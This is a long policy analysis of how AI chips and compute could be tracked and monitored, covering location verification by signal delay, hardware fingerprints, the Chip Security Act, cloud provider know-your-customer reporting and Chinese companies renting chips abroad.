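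Investigators often need the seller's records, even when the seller isn't a suspect. American prosecutors have subpoenaed Nvidia for information about Megaspeed and the Supermicro servers. They regard Nvidia as a witness, according to The Straits Times' *US Department of Justice sent Nvidia subpoenas for help*. If sellers had to report sales routinely, a monitor would have this information before anyone suspected a crime, though only for the first few owners.

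If anyone has records of the next stage, transit countries do. In March 2025, Malaysia's trade minister said that the United States had asked his country to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips (Fortune, 2025) and that a task force would tighten the rules. In December 2026, his successor admitted that the government did not know who was importing the chips, which suggests that it had made little progress.

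Without such records, outsiders see very little. The research group C4ADS (2026) searched Southeast Asian trade data and found 50 diverted shipments between 2023 and 2025, worth a total of about $13.4 million. Chinese government records showed that universities and research institutes had bought another 56 restricted chips. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the problem, and the American indictments, which involve billions of dollars, support this. The findings are mainly useful for identifying particular routes and buyers.

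### Paying for tips

Smuggling requires brokers, shippers, accountants and warehouse staff, any of whom might report it. In May 2026 the US Senate passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would pay whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines collected because of their information. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls, would have to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report. The bill would also bar employers from punishing staff who lawfully report violations. According to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, the bill then went to the House of Representatives.

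A reward could help reveal how much smuggling goes undetected, which is the largest unknown in the smuggling estimates. One good informant can also expose years of earlier shipments, as Epoch AI notes about repeat offenders in general. But the government pays the reward only from money it collects, so an employee of a foreign broker that has no assets in the United States might take a serious risk and receive nothing.

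Congress was also considering the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks and make manufacturers report credible information that their chips had been diverted, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. In December 2026, congressional leaders agreed to attach the act to the annual defence bill, which had not yet passed when Eastland described the deal in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

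### Chips that tracking would miss

A registry that starts today will contain no old chips unless their owners declare them. These chips will make up a smaller share of the world's computing power as the total grows. If the total kept growing 2.5 times a year, the chips that existed at the start would make up 40% of it after one year and 16% after two. But the old chips would still work, and there would still be about as many of them. Nvidia's older A100 counts as roughly a third of an H100. A low compute threshold could therefore leave the monitor looking for old hardware long after that hardware had stopped mattering to the leading companies.

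Diverted chips are harder to recover than old ones, because their holders already have a reason not to declare them. Tracking new chips would still limit the supply of replacements. Chips in a hidden cluster fail in ordinary use, and the owner would have to buy more in a market that the monitor was watching.

Most proposals exclude consumer graphics cards. Koopmanschap and Barten leave them out, and leave open whether they could be used to break an agreement. Epoch AI's count also covers only dedicated AI chips. Adding consumer cards to a registry would mean recording sales to millions of gamers and small businesses, though the cards are much less suited to large training runs. Counts of HBM and advanced packaging, which AI chips need, would also miss consumer cards, which generally use neither. Excluding them is sensible at high thresholds, but more doubtful under the proposal by Scher and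 colleagues to limit unmonitored hardware to 16 H100-equivalents, which a fairly small room of gaming computers could match in rated performance.

Chinese-made chips are the largest gap in chip tracking that nobody outside China can close. In 2025, Huawei overtook Nvidia as the main source of AI computing power in China, at least by rated speed and excluding smuggled chips. Nvidia publishes its earnings, but outsiders know Huawei's chip sales only through third-party analysts, according to *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman). Epoch AI doesn't divide the Chinese total among individual companies, so a monitor can't tell which ones to approach.

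Chinese production of AI chips is still small by world standards. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and that the figure could fall to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei can't get foreign memory. Foreign memory makers' sales records have given outsiders their best view of Chinese production. Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million HBM stacks to Chinese customers in December 2024 alone, before new American restrictions largely closed that market. The restrictions hold back Huawei's production, but they also make those records less useful for estimating it, and the records will become almost useless as China makes more of its own memory.

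If China joined an agreement, inspectors could count chips at its factories as they would at TSMC's. If it stayed out, foreign states would have to rely on intelligence, satellite images and analysts' sales estimates. These sources partly depend on one another. For example, an error in the estimate of Huawei's sales would also distort the satellite-based estimate of computing power at its Horinger campus.

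## Checking where a chip is by signal delay

Location verification lets a monitor check remotely whether a chip is roughly where a registry lists it. The best-studied method measures how long a signal takes to travel to the chip and back.

### From a delay to a distance

The monitor needs trusted servers at known places, called landmarks. Each chip needs a secret key, a long number that the manufacturer stores in the hardware. A check then has three steps:

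1. A landmark sends the chip a random number that nobody could have predicted.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back.
3. The landmark verifies the signature and notes how long the round trip took.

The signature shows which chip replied, and the random number stops anyone from replaying an old reply.

Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 km per second, two-thirds of the speed of light in a vacuum. That is 200 km per millisecond. The signal has to go there and back, so

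maximum distance = 200 km per millisecond × round-trip time ÷ 2

A signal round trip of 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,000 km of the landmark. The formula for this distance comes from *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper by Brass and Aarne for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank.

One measurement places the chip within a circle, and measurements from more landmarks shrink the possible area. Suppose two landmarks 1,000 km apart each measure a delay of 6 milliseconds. Each circle has a radius of 600 km and an area of 1.1 million square kilometres. The chip must be where the circles overlap, a lens 200 km wide and 660 km long with an area of about 90,000 square kilometres. A third landmark 600 km north of the lens's centre, also measuring 6 milliseconds, would rule out the southern half and leave about 45,000 square kilometres, roughly the area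 of Estonia.

Real networks make these areas larger because data rarely takes the shortest route and congestion adds delay. The formula still gives a true limit. IAPS gives the example of a message from Moscow to New York that passes through St Petersburg, Stockholm, Munich, Stockholm again and Helsinki, travelling 11,050 km to cover a distance of about 7,500 km.

How precisely signal delay can locate a chip depends mostly on whether there is a landmark nearby. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, tested this on rented machines. With 30 landmarks responding, the smallest circle around a machine said to be in Sofia had a radius of 3,168 km, and timing alone couldn't rule out Reykjavik. They then checked an Nvidia B200 using a public network of measurement devices. With 168 usable readings, they placed it within 44 km of the data centre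 its provider had named and ruled out all 11 false locations they tried. The nearest device measured a delay of 0.79 milliseconds, which means the chip was at most 79 km from that device. They placed an older V100 chip, which had no device so close, within 270 km of its stated site. These are good results for cooperative hosts, but the test did not include a host trying to mislead the landmarks.

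A monitor can also shrink the circles by calibrating them. A later design paper, also called *Location Verification for AI Chips*, proposes that landmarks first measure the delays between one another, then fit a curve that gives a maximum distance for each delay, with about 95% of the observed distances falling below it. Each landmark would time the chip about 20 times and keep the fastest result. The paper cites research that achieved a median error under 100 km in Europe using 80 landmarks. But a calibrated circle is a statistical estimate rather than a physical limit, so some chips with truthfully reported locations will fall outside it. The paper therefore proposes waiting for a pattern of suspicious readings over hours or days before flagging a chip.

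An error of 100 km is usually small enough to identify the country, but not near some borders. The Polish city of Gdańsk, for example, is only about 100 km from the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad, a difference of one millisecond in the round trip. The method also can't identify a building, so it could not distinguish OpenAI's campus at Abilene from Microsoft's site next door.

### Why delay can't fake nearness

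Whoever holds a chip can delay its replies to make it seem further away than it is, but can't make a signal travel faster than light. Shanghai is about 3,800 km from Singapore, so a signal sent by fibre from Singapore to Shanghai and back would take at least 38 milliseconds. If the owner of a chip in Shanghai claimed it was in Singapore, and the limit for a reply to a landmark there was 5 milliseconds, the chip would fail the check. Sending the reply through a proxy would only add to the delay.

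A short delay is therefore strong evidence that a chip is near the landmark, but a long delay proves very little, because the chip may be far away or the connection may be bad. So the rule has to require owners to show that their chips are near an approved landmark. If monitors instead had to prove that a chip was in a forbidden country, slow replies could prevent them from ever doing so. IAPS treats the method as nearly ready for confirming that a chip is not in a restricted country, but treats finding a chip anywhere in the world as unsolved.

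Calibrating to ordinary internet speeds weakens the guarantee a little, because a chip on an unusually fast private line could look closer than it is. The monitor can avoid this by using the speed of light in a vacuum, 300,000 km per second, which no signal can exceed. But every circle then becomes 50% wider, and the monitor can no longer confirm the location of many chips that are where they should be. Based on informal tests with real network data, IAPS thinks this might happen in more than half of cases.

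### Satellites and internet addresses

Satellite positioning, such as GPS, is far more precise than signal delay, locating a receiver to within about 3 to 100 metres. But it is poorly suited to data centres, because the receiver needs a clear signal from several satellites, and metal and electrical interference disrupt that signal. The chip or its server would also need an antenna.

The bigger problem is that GPS signals can be forged. A GPS receiver calculates its position from the signals it picks up, and civilian signals are unencrypted, so a nearby transmitter can imitate them. A receiver that is working normally then gives the monitor a false position. IAPS cites researchers who fooled receivers with about $200 of equipment, and others who steered an $80 million yacht off course without its instruments registering the change. Europe's Galileo satellites offer authenticated signals, which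 are harder to forge. The later *Location Verification for AI Chips* suggests using these as a supplement for data centres near borders, if the owners agree to install antennas.

An internet address is weaker evidence of a chip's location than signal delay. The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* (2026) reported that in October 2026 the security firm Lava found 32 of Nvidia's B300 chips at addresses that appeared to be in China. Lava warned that the traffic might only have passed through China on its way from chips elsewhere. A signed reply from the chips to a landmark in China within a few milliseconds would have settled the question.

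### Nvidia's own software

Nvidia's recent data-centre chips can already do the signing as part of confidential computing, the security feature that inspectors might also use to check workloads. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports a successful demonstration of the delay method on H100s.

In December 2025, Reuters reported that Nvidia had built its own location software. According to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*, customers could choose to install the software, which would estimate a chip's location from its communication delay with Nvidia's servers. It would work first on Blackwell chips, which include the B200 and B300, and Nvidia was looking into supporting the two previous generations.

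Nvidia sells this software as Fleet Intelligence, a tool for monitoring large numbers of chips. Its use had been optional, but on 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that some overseas neoclouds (cloud providers that specialise in AI) will have to use it to verify which chips they have, and where, for audits by the US Commerce Department. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that Nvidia will also check customers' sites after delivery.

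The announcement followed a long argument over whether tracking was possible. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements in a proposed law "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, one of the law's sponsors, later said that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him tracking was feasible. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) notes that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment. Nvidia is now requiring customers to use the software, so Foster's account matters less.

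Checking location this way is feasible but not widespread. Fleet Intelligence covers just over 100,000 chips. Even if all were B300s, they would amount to about 250,000 H100-equivalents, little more than 1% of the world's AI computing power in mid-2026. Nvidia hasn't said what will happen to a customer that doesn't comply, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

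It is also unclear how well the software would work against a dishonest customer. According to CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag, Nvidia vẫn tung ra cách* (2026), a Vietnamese account, the software collects readings at the data centre, including network delay, power use and temperature, and signs them with the chip's certificate before sending them to Nvidia. The signature protects the readings from alteration on the way, but it doesn't show that they were accurate when collected. In the designs from the research literature, the landmark times the signal, so the monitor doesn't have to trust a clock in the customer's building.

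Nvidia runs the landmark servers and the American government audits the results, so a foreign state or an international inspectorate would need either Nvidia's cooperation or landmark servers of its own.

### Hardware fingerprints

All these checks rely on the secret key staying inside the chip. Someone who extracted it could leave a decoy near the landmark to sign replies and move the real chip elsewhere. Scher and Thiergart call this the main security problem for remote location checks. Nvidia did not design confidential computing to resist advanced attacks by people with physical access to the chip.

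In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel (2026) propose identifying the chip by its physical quirks instead, since no two chips are manufactured exactly alike. In their test, the parts of a chip repeatedly compete to add one to a shared counter, and the order in which they succeed differs slightly from chip to chip. A starting number, or seed, changes the details of the test, so each seed produces a different fingerprint. The manufacturer would record fingerprints for many seeds before selling a chip. The monitor would later send the chip one of those seeds, using each seed only once, and compare the answer with the record.

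A test of this method used 24 rented H200 chips, with two seeds and ten runs per seed on each chip. For each seed, eight runs formed the record and the other two served as the later check. A single run identified the right chip 98.8% of the time, and the better of two runs did so every time.

Twenty-four is a small sample, and Tee and Happel acknowledge that they haven't shown that fingerprints survive years of use, transport or temperature changes. They also haven't shown that nobody could imitate a chip in software. A weekly check over five years needs 260 seeds. With eight 2.9-second runs per seed, the factory would spend about an hour and 40 minutes recording each chip's fingerprints.

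Those 2.9 seconds of computing are a bigger problem when the fingerprint has to prove location. The monitor calculates the travel time by subtracting the expected computing time from the total delay. If the owner found a way to finish the computation 1% faster, that would free 29 milliseconds, enough to hide a move of 2,900 km. Tee and Happel recognise the problem, and their proposal depends on solving it. Unless it is solved, a fingerprint can show that the right chip exists somewhere, but not that it is near the landmark.

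Alpay and Alpay use a different fingerprint, a map of how long each part of the chip takes to reach different regions of memory. The map hardly changed during six hours at full load, and it separated two chips perfectly. But those chips were different products, so the test doesn't show that the map can distinguish one B200 from another. They rely on earlier research for that. They also argue that combining the map with network timing prevents a decoy from answering for the real chip. The test doesn't establish this, because in the B200 measurement the timed replies came from a network port on the host machine, not from the AI chip. A certificate that records both results therefore doesn't prove that one device produced them.

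### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act is the American proposal to make such checks compulsory. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it on 9 May 2025, and a bipartisan group introduced a House version six days later. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) described the bill at the time as requiring a location verification mechanism on export-controlled chips.

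The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 is broader. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips that companies export, re-export or transfer abroad. The mechanism would have to provide a reliable way to verify whether a chip has gone to a forbidden destination, as far as is practicable with techniques available at enactment. It could consist of signal checks, company statements or site inspections.

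The act could therefore take effect without anyone measuring a delay, depending largely on what the Commerce Department chooses. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the bill describes its audits as "periodic", which doesn't mean random or at short notice. An owner who knew the date could move chips before the auditors arrived. Rehman isn't a lawyer, but this reading follows from the text, and the department could fix this by ordering surprise visits.

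The act would also cover only chips outside the United States, which account for 28% of the AI computing power sold since 2022. That makes sense for export control, but a monitor of an international agreement would need the same information about American data centres.

By November 2026 the Senate had included the act in its version of the annual defence bill. The Trump administration had discussed it with lawmakers but not endorsed it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). The December deal to attach the act to the final bill left it almost unchanged. Eastland describes the requirement at that point as a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism, which suggests that the act still allowed a choice of methods. Congress has passed the defence bill every year for half a century, so the act will probably become law.

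### Objections and replies

#### Silent chips

Delay checks can't locate a chip in a crate, a warehouse or a data centre that its owner has disconnected from the internet. Avellar (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, accepts that the checks reveal little before a chip is in service, which is when smugglers usually divert it. She proposes using them as a first alarm, followed by a video tour or site visit when something looks wrong. For data centres that must stay offline, the act's supporters suggest on-site audits.

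A missing response is a useful warning only if the monitor knows which chips should respond, so the method needs a registry. Even with one, some chips will fail to respond for ordinary reasons, such as repair or storage. If 1% of a million registered chips were offline for these reasons at any given time, that would be 10,000 chips. That many H100s could complete a 10²⁵ FLOP training run in a month, so the monitor would have to find out which chips were really out of use.

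Chips could instead be built to slow down or stop working when they fail a check, which would make smuggled chips worth much less. The later *Location Verification for AI Chips* would allow this only after thorough testing, because an error could shut down an honest customer's chips. The Chip Security Act doesn't require this feature, so under the Act a diverted chip that stopped responding to checks would keep running.

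#### Tampering

One worry is that a state could extract a chip's key. Ansari replies that the hardware only has to reveal tampering, as nuclear inspectors' equipment does, rather than prevent it. This requires someone to inspect the chip later, so it brings back some of the inspections that remote checks were supposed to replace.

The strength of the objection depends on who is cheating. IAPS distinguishes companies that would take few risks, companies that would spend heavily but don't want to be caught, and states that don't care about being caught. Delay checks would deter most of the first group and make cheating expensive for the second. A smuggler moving thousands of chips would have to defeat the key on every chip, unless the chips all shared a flaw. Current chips offer little assurance against the third group. The method is therefore much better suited to export controls on commercial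 buyers than to a treaty between rival states.

#### Security risks

Soon after the bill appeared, Joseph Hoefer argued in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage* (2025) that location features would give attackers a new way in and could reveal sensitive sites. He was writing mostly about beacons, GPS parts and chips that "call home". The Chinese government has raised a related worry. According to PC Gamer's *Nvidia's AI chips can reportedly be tracked*, it summoned Nvidia in 2025 over possible backdoors in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, and Nvidia's security chief responded by rejecting backdoors and kill switches altogether.

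A delay check uses a signing feature that the chip already has, so it needs no beacon or new part, and it reveals the chip's region but not its address. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a campaign page supporting the bill, quotes a clause saying that the act can't be read as requiring a kill switch. The clause answers the kill-switch objection to the act as written. But Foster plans to propose a stricter law in 2027 that would require every advanced chip to verify a licence before going online, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). Foreign buyers therefore have some reason to expect the requirements to grow.

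Monitoring software can also leak data. Lava found the 32 B300s because their owners had left an Nvidia monitoring tool open to the internet. The same mistake exposed details of more than 12,000 chips at nearly 300 organisations worldwide. That tool isn't used for location checks, but owners could leave location-checking software exposed in the same way.

#### The burden on lawful buyers

Hoefer also expects honest companies to pay for the system while smugglers carry on as before. The costs seem modest. IAPS estimated that a software-only scheme would take less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. In September 2026, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) found that signal checks were the cheapest of the act's options, according to Infobae. IAPS's figure may not include what each customer would spend on changing firewalls and dealing with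 false alarms.

Location checks might also benefit lawful buyers. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests that owners could use them to prove they hadn't passed chips on, which would reduce their other paperwork. IAPS adds that governments might then need fewer blanket export bans. Both benefits depend on governments relaxing existing rules in return, but the Chip Security Act, as its supporters and critics describe it, mainly adds a requirement.

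#### Location and user

Hoefer points out that a chip in Singapore could be serving an American company's customers in the region or training a model for a firm with ties to China. Supporters of location checks don't dispute this, and the later *Location Verification for AI Chips* says that its system can't detect a restricted company that rents chips in a permitted country.

Renting chips abroad, which a location check wouldn't reveal, may already be common. In November 2026, the research group UnemploymentLabs compared the published weights of several Chinese models, including DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K3.1, with the patterns that different chips leave when they generate a model's random starting values. The weights matched the patterns of Nvidia chips, including Blackwells, which Chinese companies can't legally import. But the researchers couldn't tell where the chips were or how the developers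 had got access to them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained using*. If the developers had rented them in Malaysia, the chips would have passed every location check during training.

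## What cloud providers can report about their customers

A company that rents out chips has to know whom to bill, so its business records are the best evidence of who is using a rented facility. Location checks can't show this. The records also give some idea of what the chips are running.

### What a provider already knows

A cloud provider knows the customer's name, how the customer pays and what it has ordered. Ansari lists the technical data that providers also collect for commercial reasons: the type of chip, chip-hours, how the chips are connected, how much power they draw and how much traffic crosses the network. Heim and Egan point out in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service* that standard billing is enough for a provider to monitor and limit how much computing power each customer uses.

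A cloud provider normally doesn't see a customer's training data or code, and it knows the purpose of the work only if the customer states one. This is partly by choice. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) notes that providers generally say they don't monitor customers' workloads, partly to protect privacy, although they technically could. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) concludes that a provider can't verify what data went into a model, or whether the developer ran a particular safety test, without direct access to the customer's code and data. Confidential computing might eventually let customers prove such details without revealing anything else.

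Heim and colleagues propose four roles for cloud providers in regulation. Providers would secure models against theft, record how much computing power each customer uses, verify customers' identities and some facts about their workloads, and enforce the rules by cutting off customers who break them. Record keeping and verification matter most to a monitor. Providers already collect most of the data they would need to store for record keeping, but verification also requires them to analyse those records and question customers, much as a bank asks about a suspicious transfer.

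Neither role involves automatically sending anything to a government. Providers could hold their records until they receive a warrant, or they could have a duty to report every large training run. Warrants protect customers' privacy better, but a monitor that relies on them will learn only about customers it already suspects.

### Renting a service, a machine or a room

Companies that call themselves cloud or data centre providers sell quite different things, and some know very little about what happens on the chips.

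| Arrangement | What the provider supplies | What it normally knows |
|---|---|---|
| Managed cloud service | Chips, plus software that assigns jobs to them | The customer, chip-hours, when each job starts and stops, how busy the chips are |
| Whole machines | Servers and a network, on which the customer installs its own software | The customer, the number of machines and hours, power use, traffic through the provider's network |
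| Building space | A room, electricity and cooling for the tenant's own chips | The tenant, the space and the electricity use |

With a managed service, the provider's software logs jobs. A customer that rents whole machines does its own scheduling, so the provider can't tell from the hours it bills whether the machines ran one enormous job or a hundred small ones. The provider can still measure power and network traffic.

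A landlord that only rents out data center space can report who signed the lease and how much electricity the tenant uses. It may not know the model or number of the chips, and if the tenant rents them to somebody else, it may not know who uses them. Tan cites a forecast that the Southeast Asian market for such space will grow 42% faster than the rest of the world's over the next five to seven years. Much of the recent concern about foreign access to chips is about that region, so this arrangement, which gives monitors the least information, is spreading where they need it most.

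The data a reporting law collects depends on how it defines the companies that must report. At Abilene, a law covering "data centre operators" might apply only to Crusoe, which runs the buildings, and collect a figure in megawatts. To collect chip-hours, the law would have to cover Oracle, which rents out the chips.

### One large order

Suppose a company asks a cloud provider for 20,000 H100s for 90 days. The provider first runs a know-your-customer (KYC) check to establish who the customer really is. In the version Ansari describes, the provider asks for the company's beneficial owners (the people who ultimately own or control it), its key staff and the purpose of the order. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, the bill would be about $86 million, so the provider can afford to investigate the customer properly.

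By the end of the rental, the usage record shows 20,000 × 24 × 90 = 43.2 million chip-hours. The provider can turn this into an upper bound on training:

maximum training FLOP = chip-hours × 3,600 × peak FLOP per second

At the H100's peak of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic, the customer could have used at most 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Training in 8-bit arithmetic, which is twice as fast, would raise the maximum to 3.1 × 10²⁶. Real training runs don't reach the peak rate, and at a more typical 40% of the 16-bit peak, the total would be 6 × 10²⁵. The chip-hours therefore can't be used to determine whether this customer crossed a compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP.

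They would be enough to answer the question for a smaller order. A customer that rented 5,000 H100s for the same period could not have performed more than 7.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP on them, even running 8-bit arithmetic at full speed. A regulator could skip investigating that customer unless the customer had more chips elsewhere.

Chip-hours are much more useful for clearing a customer than for proving a violation. The 43.2 million hours include every experiment, failed run and answer to a user, so the largest single training run may have been far below the maximum. Heim and colleagues suggest asking the customer to explain its usage. The customer might say, for example, that it trained several small models instead of one large one. The provider would compare the explanation with the usage data and refer any inconsistency to the regulator.

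Providers can warn the regulator before the rental ends. Ansari describes a proposal by Egan and Heim under which providers would keep a running total of chip-hours and issue warnings at fixed fractions of a threshold. If the rule assumes chips run at 40% of the 16-bit peak, 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours, and the example customer would reach half of that on day 73. If the rule assumes full speed, the same warning comes on day 29. The more cautious full-speed assumption gives the regulator six more weeks, but it also produces more warnings about customers who never come near the threshold.

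The eventual report could contain the customer's verified identity and owners, the type and number of chips, the dates, the chip-hours, the maximum FLOP and the customer's explanation, but none of this would reveal the model. If the explanation was unconvincing, the provider could suspend the account, which Heim and colleagues rate "highly feasible" because providers already do it. They also suggest a provider could withhold the chips until the customer showed it had notified the government of a planned run.

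### Telling training from inference

During a large training run, the chips draw a lot of power at a fairly steady rate and exchange a lot of data with one another, but send little to the outside. Inference mostly runs on smaller groups of chips that exchange less data, and its load rises and falls with the number of users.

Providers can measure these differences without reading any files. Ansari reports that classifiers, programs that sort workloads into types, have identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures. The classifiers used the cluster's power and network bandwidth, and each machine's processor core and memory activity. They were trained on data from collections such as the MIT Supercloud Dataset.

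A classifier that correctly labels 95% of training runs and 95% of other workloads would still raise many false alarms. If a provider has 1,000 large workloads, of which 50 are training runs, the classifier would flag about 48 of the training runs and about 48 other workloads, so about half of its alarms would be wrong. The provider could check each alarm by asking the customer, but a regulator couldn't treat an alarm as proof.

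Some AI work doesn't fall clearly under either training or inference. Developers use finished models to generate synthetic data for training the next one, which looks like inference to a provider. Even a classifier that labelled every job correctly would understate how much computing power went into the new model.

Ansari rates five ways of monitoring use that are relevant to cloud providers, on a scale from "currently deployable" through "near-term" and "requires R&D" to "speculative".

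| Mechanism | Rating | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Providers' usage and billing records | Currently deployable | Each provider sees only its own customers |
| Classifying workloads | Currently deployable with cooperative customers, near-term against evasion | No systematic tests against evasion |
| KYC checks | Near-term | Providers would have to coordinate |
| Monitoring power use | Currently deployable for rough detection, near-term for identifying AI | Climate models and other scientific computing look similar |
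| Counting operations inside the chip | Requires R&D | No working prototype |

Identity checks get a lower rating than machine-learning classifiers because they need a system for sharing information between providers. Otherwise, a customer refused by one provider can go to another. Ansari considers KYC straightforward for a single provider, and banks carry out identity checks every day.

The ratings for records and classification draw heavily on Heim and colleagues, who had already called record keeping "highly feasible" and detecting large training and inference workloads "likely feasible", so the two papers' agreement is not independent confirmation.

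Counting operations inside the chip would replace the provider's estimate with a measurement. Nvidia's H100 already has performance counters, but they are meant for debugging and are accessible through the chip's system software, so a dishonest operator might alter the readings. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop a secure version, and that it would take another four years to be in enough chips to be useful.

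### Amazon and Anthropic at New Carlisle

Amazon's campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, is well suited to provider reporting. Amazon designed and owns the campus's Trainium2 chips and rents them to Anthropic, so one company holds the kinds of records that are split among Nvidia, Oracle and Crusoe at Abilene. Both Amazon and Anthropic have announced the arrangement, so a monitor can identify the customer without a KYC check.

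Amazon could report what outsiders can't see, such as how many chip-hours Anthropic uses each month and in what pattern. But the campus is so large that a monthly total would reveal little about individual training runs. The roughly 500,000 H100-equivalents that Anthropic had there at the end of 2025 could deliver about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a month at 40% of peak, five times the threshold in the 2023 US executive order. Anthropic could use four-fifths of the campus for inference and still reach that threshold within the month by training on the rest. The regulator would need workload data or Anthropic's own account to know whether it had done so.

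Amazon's records also wouldn't cover all of Anthropic's computing. Epoch AI lists Google and Amazon as Anthropic's main suppliers, and Anthropic has since rented Colossus 1 in Memphis. If Anthropic's usage at New Carlisle switched from training to inference, Amazon couldn't tell whether training had stopped or moved to another provider. A regulator would need reports from at least three companies, in a format that let it add up their figures.

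### What Chinese companies rent abroad

American export controls stop Chinese companies from buying advanced chips, but the companies have been able to rent them abroad. Tan collects the known cases. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in November 2025 that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. A month later, Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200 chips. Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models in Southeast Asian data centres. The Trump administration has also accused Moonshot AI of using Nvidia chips in East Asia, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule*.

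Tan says INF Tech's 2,300 chips would be enough to fine-tune a leading model but orders of magnitude too few to train a new one. This is fair for the very largest models, but if the chips are B200s, they are equivalent to about 5,800 H100s, which could complete a training run the size of DeepSeek-R1's in about three weeks. Tencent's order is equivalent to about 37,500 H100s, enough for a 10²⁶ FLOP run in two and a half months.

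Nobody outside the industry knows how much US computing power Chinese companies rent through the cloud. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimates that it is between 670,000 and about 9 million H100-equivalents. The upper figure starts with the roughly 20 million sold from 2022 to 2025. Subtracting sales to China and to companies that don't rent out chips leaves about 16 million. Subtracting what the leading American AI laboratories use leaves about 11 million, and a closer look at the unidentified buyers reduces the number available to rent to about 9 million. It is not realistic that Chinese companies rent all of these chips.

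The lower figure comes from press reports of actual rentals, and King thinks it is probably close to the truth. Even this figure would add about 60% to the 1.12 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI attributes to owners in China. King also cites a simulation by analysts at the newsletter ChinaTalk that gave about 1 million.

Another check is to estimate demand. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China's AI industry needs about 2.8 million H100-equivalents of computing power. This is close to the sum of the 1.12 million owned, Epoch AI's 660,000 smuggled and ChinaTalk's 1 million rented. The match is weak support because the estimates cover different dates and the author admits to "vibes-based guessing".

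The top of King's range is thirteen times the bottom, mostly because of gaps in reporting. Providers bill these customers every month, so they have figures for each one, but as far as King knows, no provider shares the total with the public or the American government.

### What the law requires

#### The 2023 order and the KYC proposal

Executive Order 14110 directed the Commerce Department to make American cloud providers verify the identity of foreign customers and report when those customers trained highly capable models. The department proposed a know-your-customer rule to carry this out in January 2024, but had not completed it when President Trump revoked the order a year later. In May 2026, Tan described the cloud as "a largely unregulated channel".

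The plan covered only foreign customers, so Amazon would have had nothing to report about Anthropic, an American company. Heim and colleagues wanted to extend the plan to American companies that use as much computing power as the most advanced models require, because a dangerous model could as easily come from a domestic developer.

#### The remote-access rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule addresses the same problem by requiring a licence to sell chips to foreign data centres that rent to companies from China and certain other countries. Its threshold of about 750 H100s is low. At 40% of peak performance, that many chips would take about 39 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP and more than a year to reach 10²⁵.

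The duty applies only if the supplier knows about these customers, but the supplier can't avoid it by not asking. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says suppliers are expected to obtain and keep records of the data centre's KYC checks, including whether restricted companies directly or indirectly own or control its customers. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the supplier must resolve the problem before shipping. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reads the rule as presuming that the supplier in that case knows of a violation. A provider therefore has to know its customers to buy more chips.

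A data centre that starts serving restricted companies above the threshold after the chips are delivered needs a licence for the change of use, even if it had no part in importing them. Data centres already doing so have 90 days from 19 November 2026, or until 17 February 2027, to get one. Systems that only recommend products or content are exempt, but anyone who relies on this exemption must file a report.

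Most of this information stays with companies. The government will see licence applications and some monthly reports. The monthly reports cover each shipment's parties and their parent companies, the destination, the product, the quantity and its computing power, but not how many chip-hours each customer used afterwards. The rule could reveal which data centres serve large Chinese customers, but it won't produce the total King was looking for unless the bureau also asks for usage data.

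The rule also leaves out data centres in the United States, because a domestic sale to an American company isn't an export. Tan had warned that restricting only foreign rentals would encourage Chinese companies to rent from American data centres instead. They may hesitate because American agencies can collect intelligence more easily at home, but the rule doesn't stop them.

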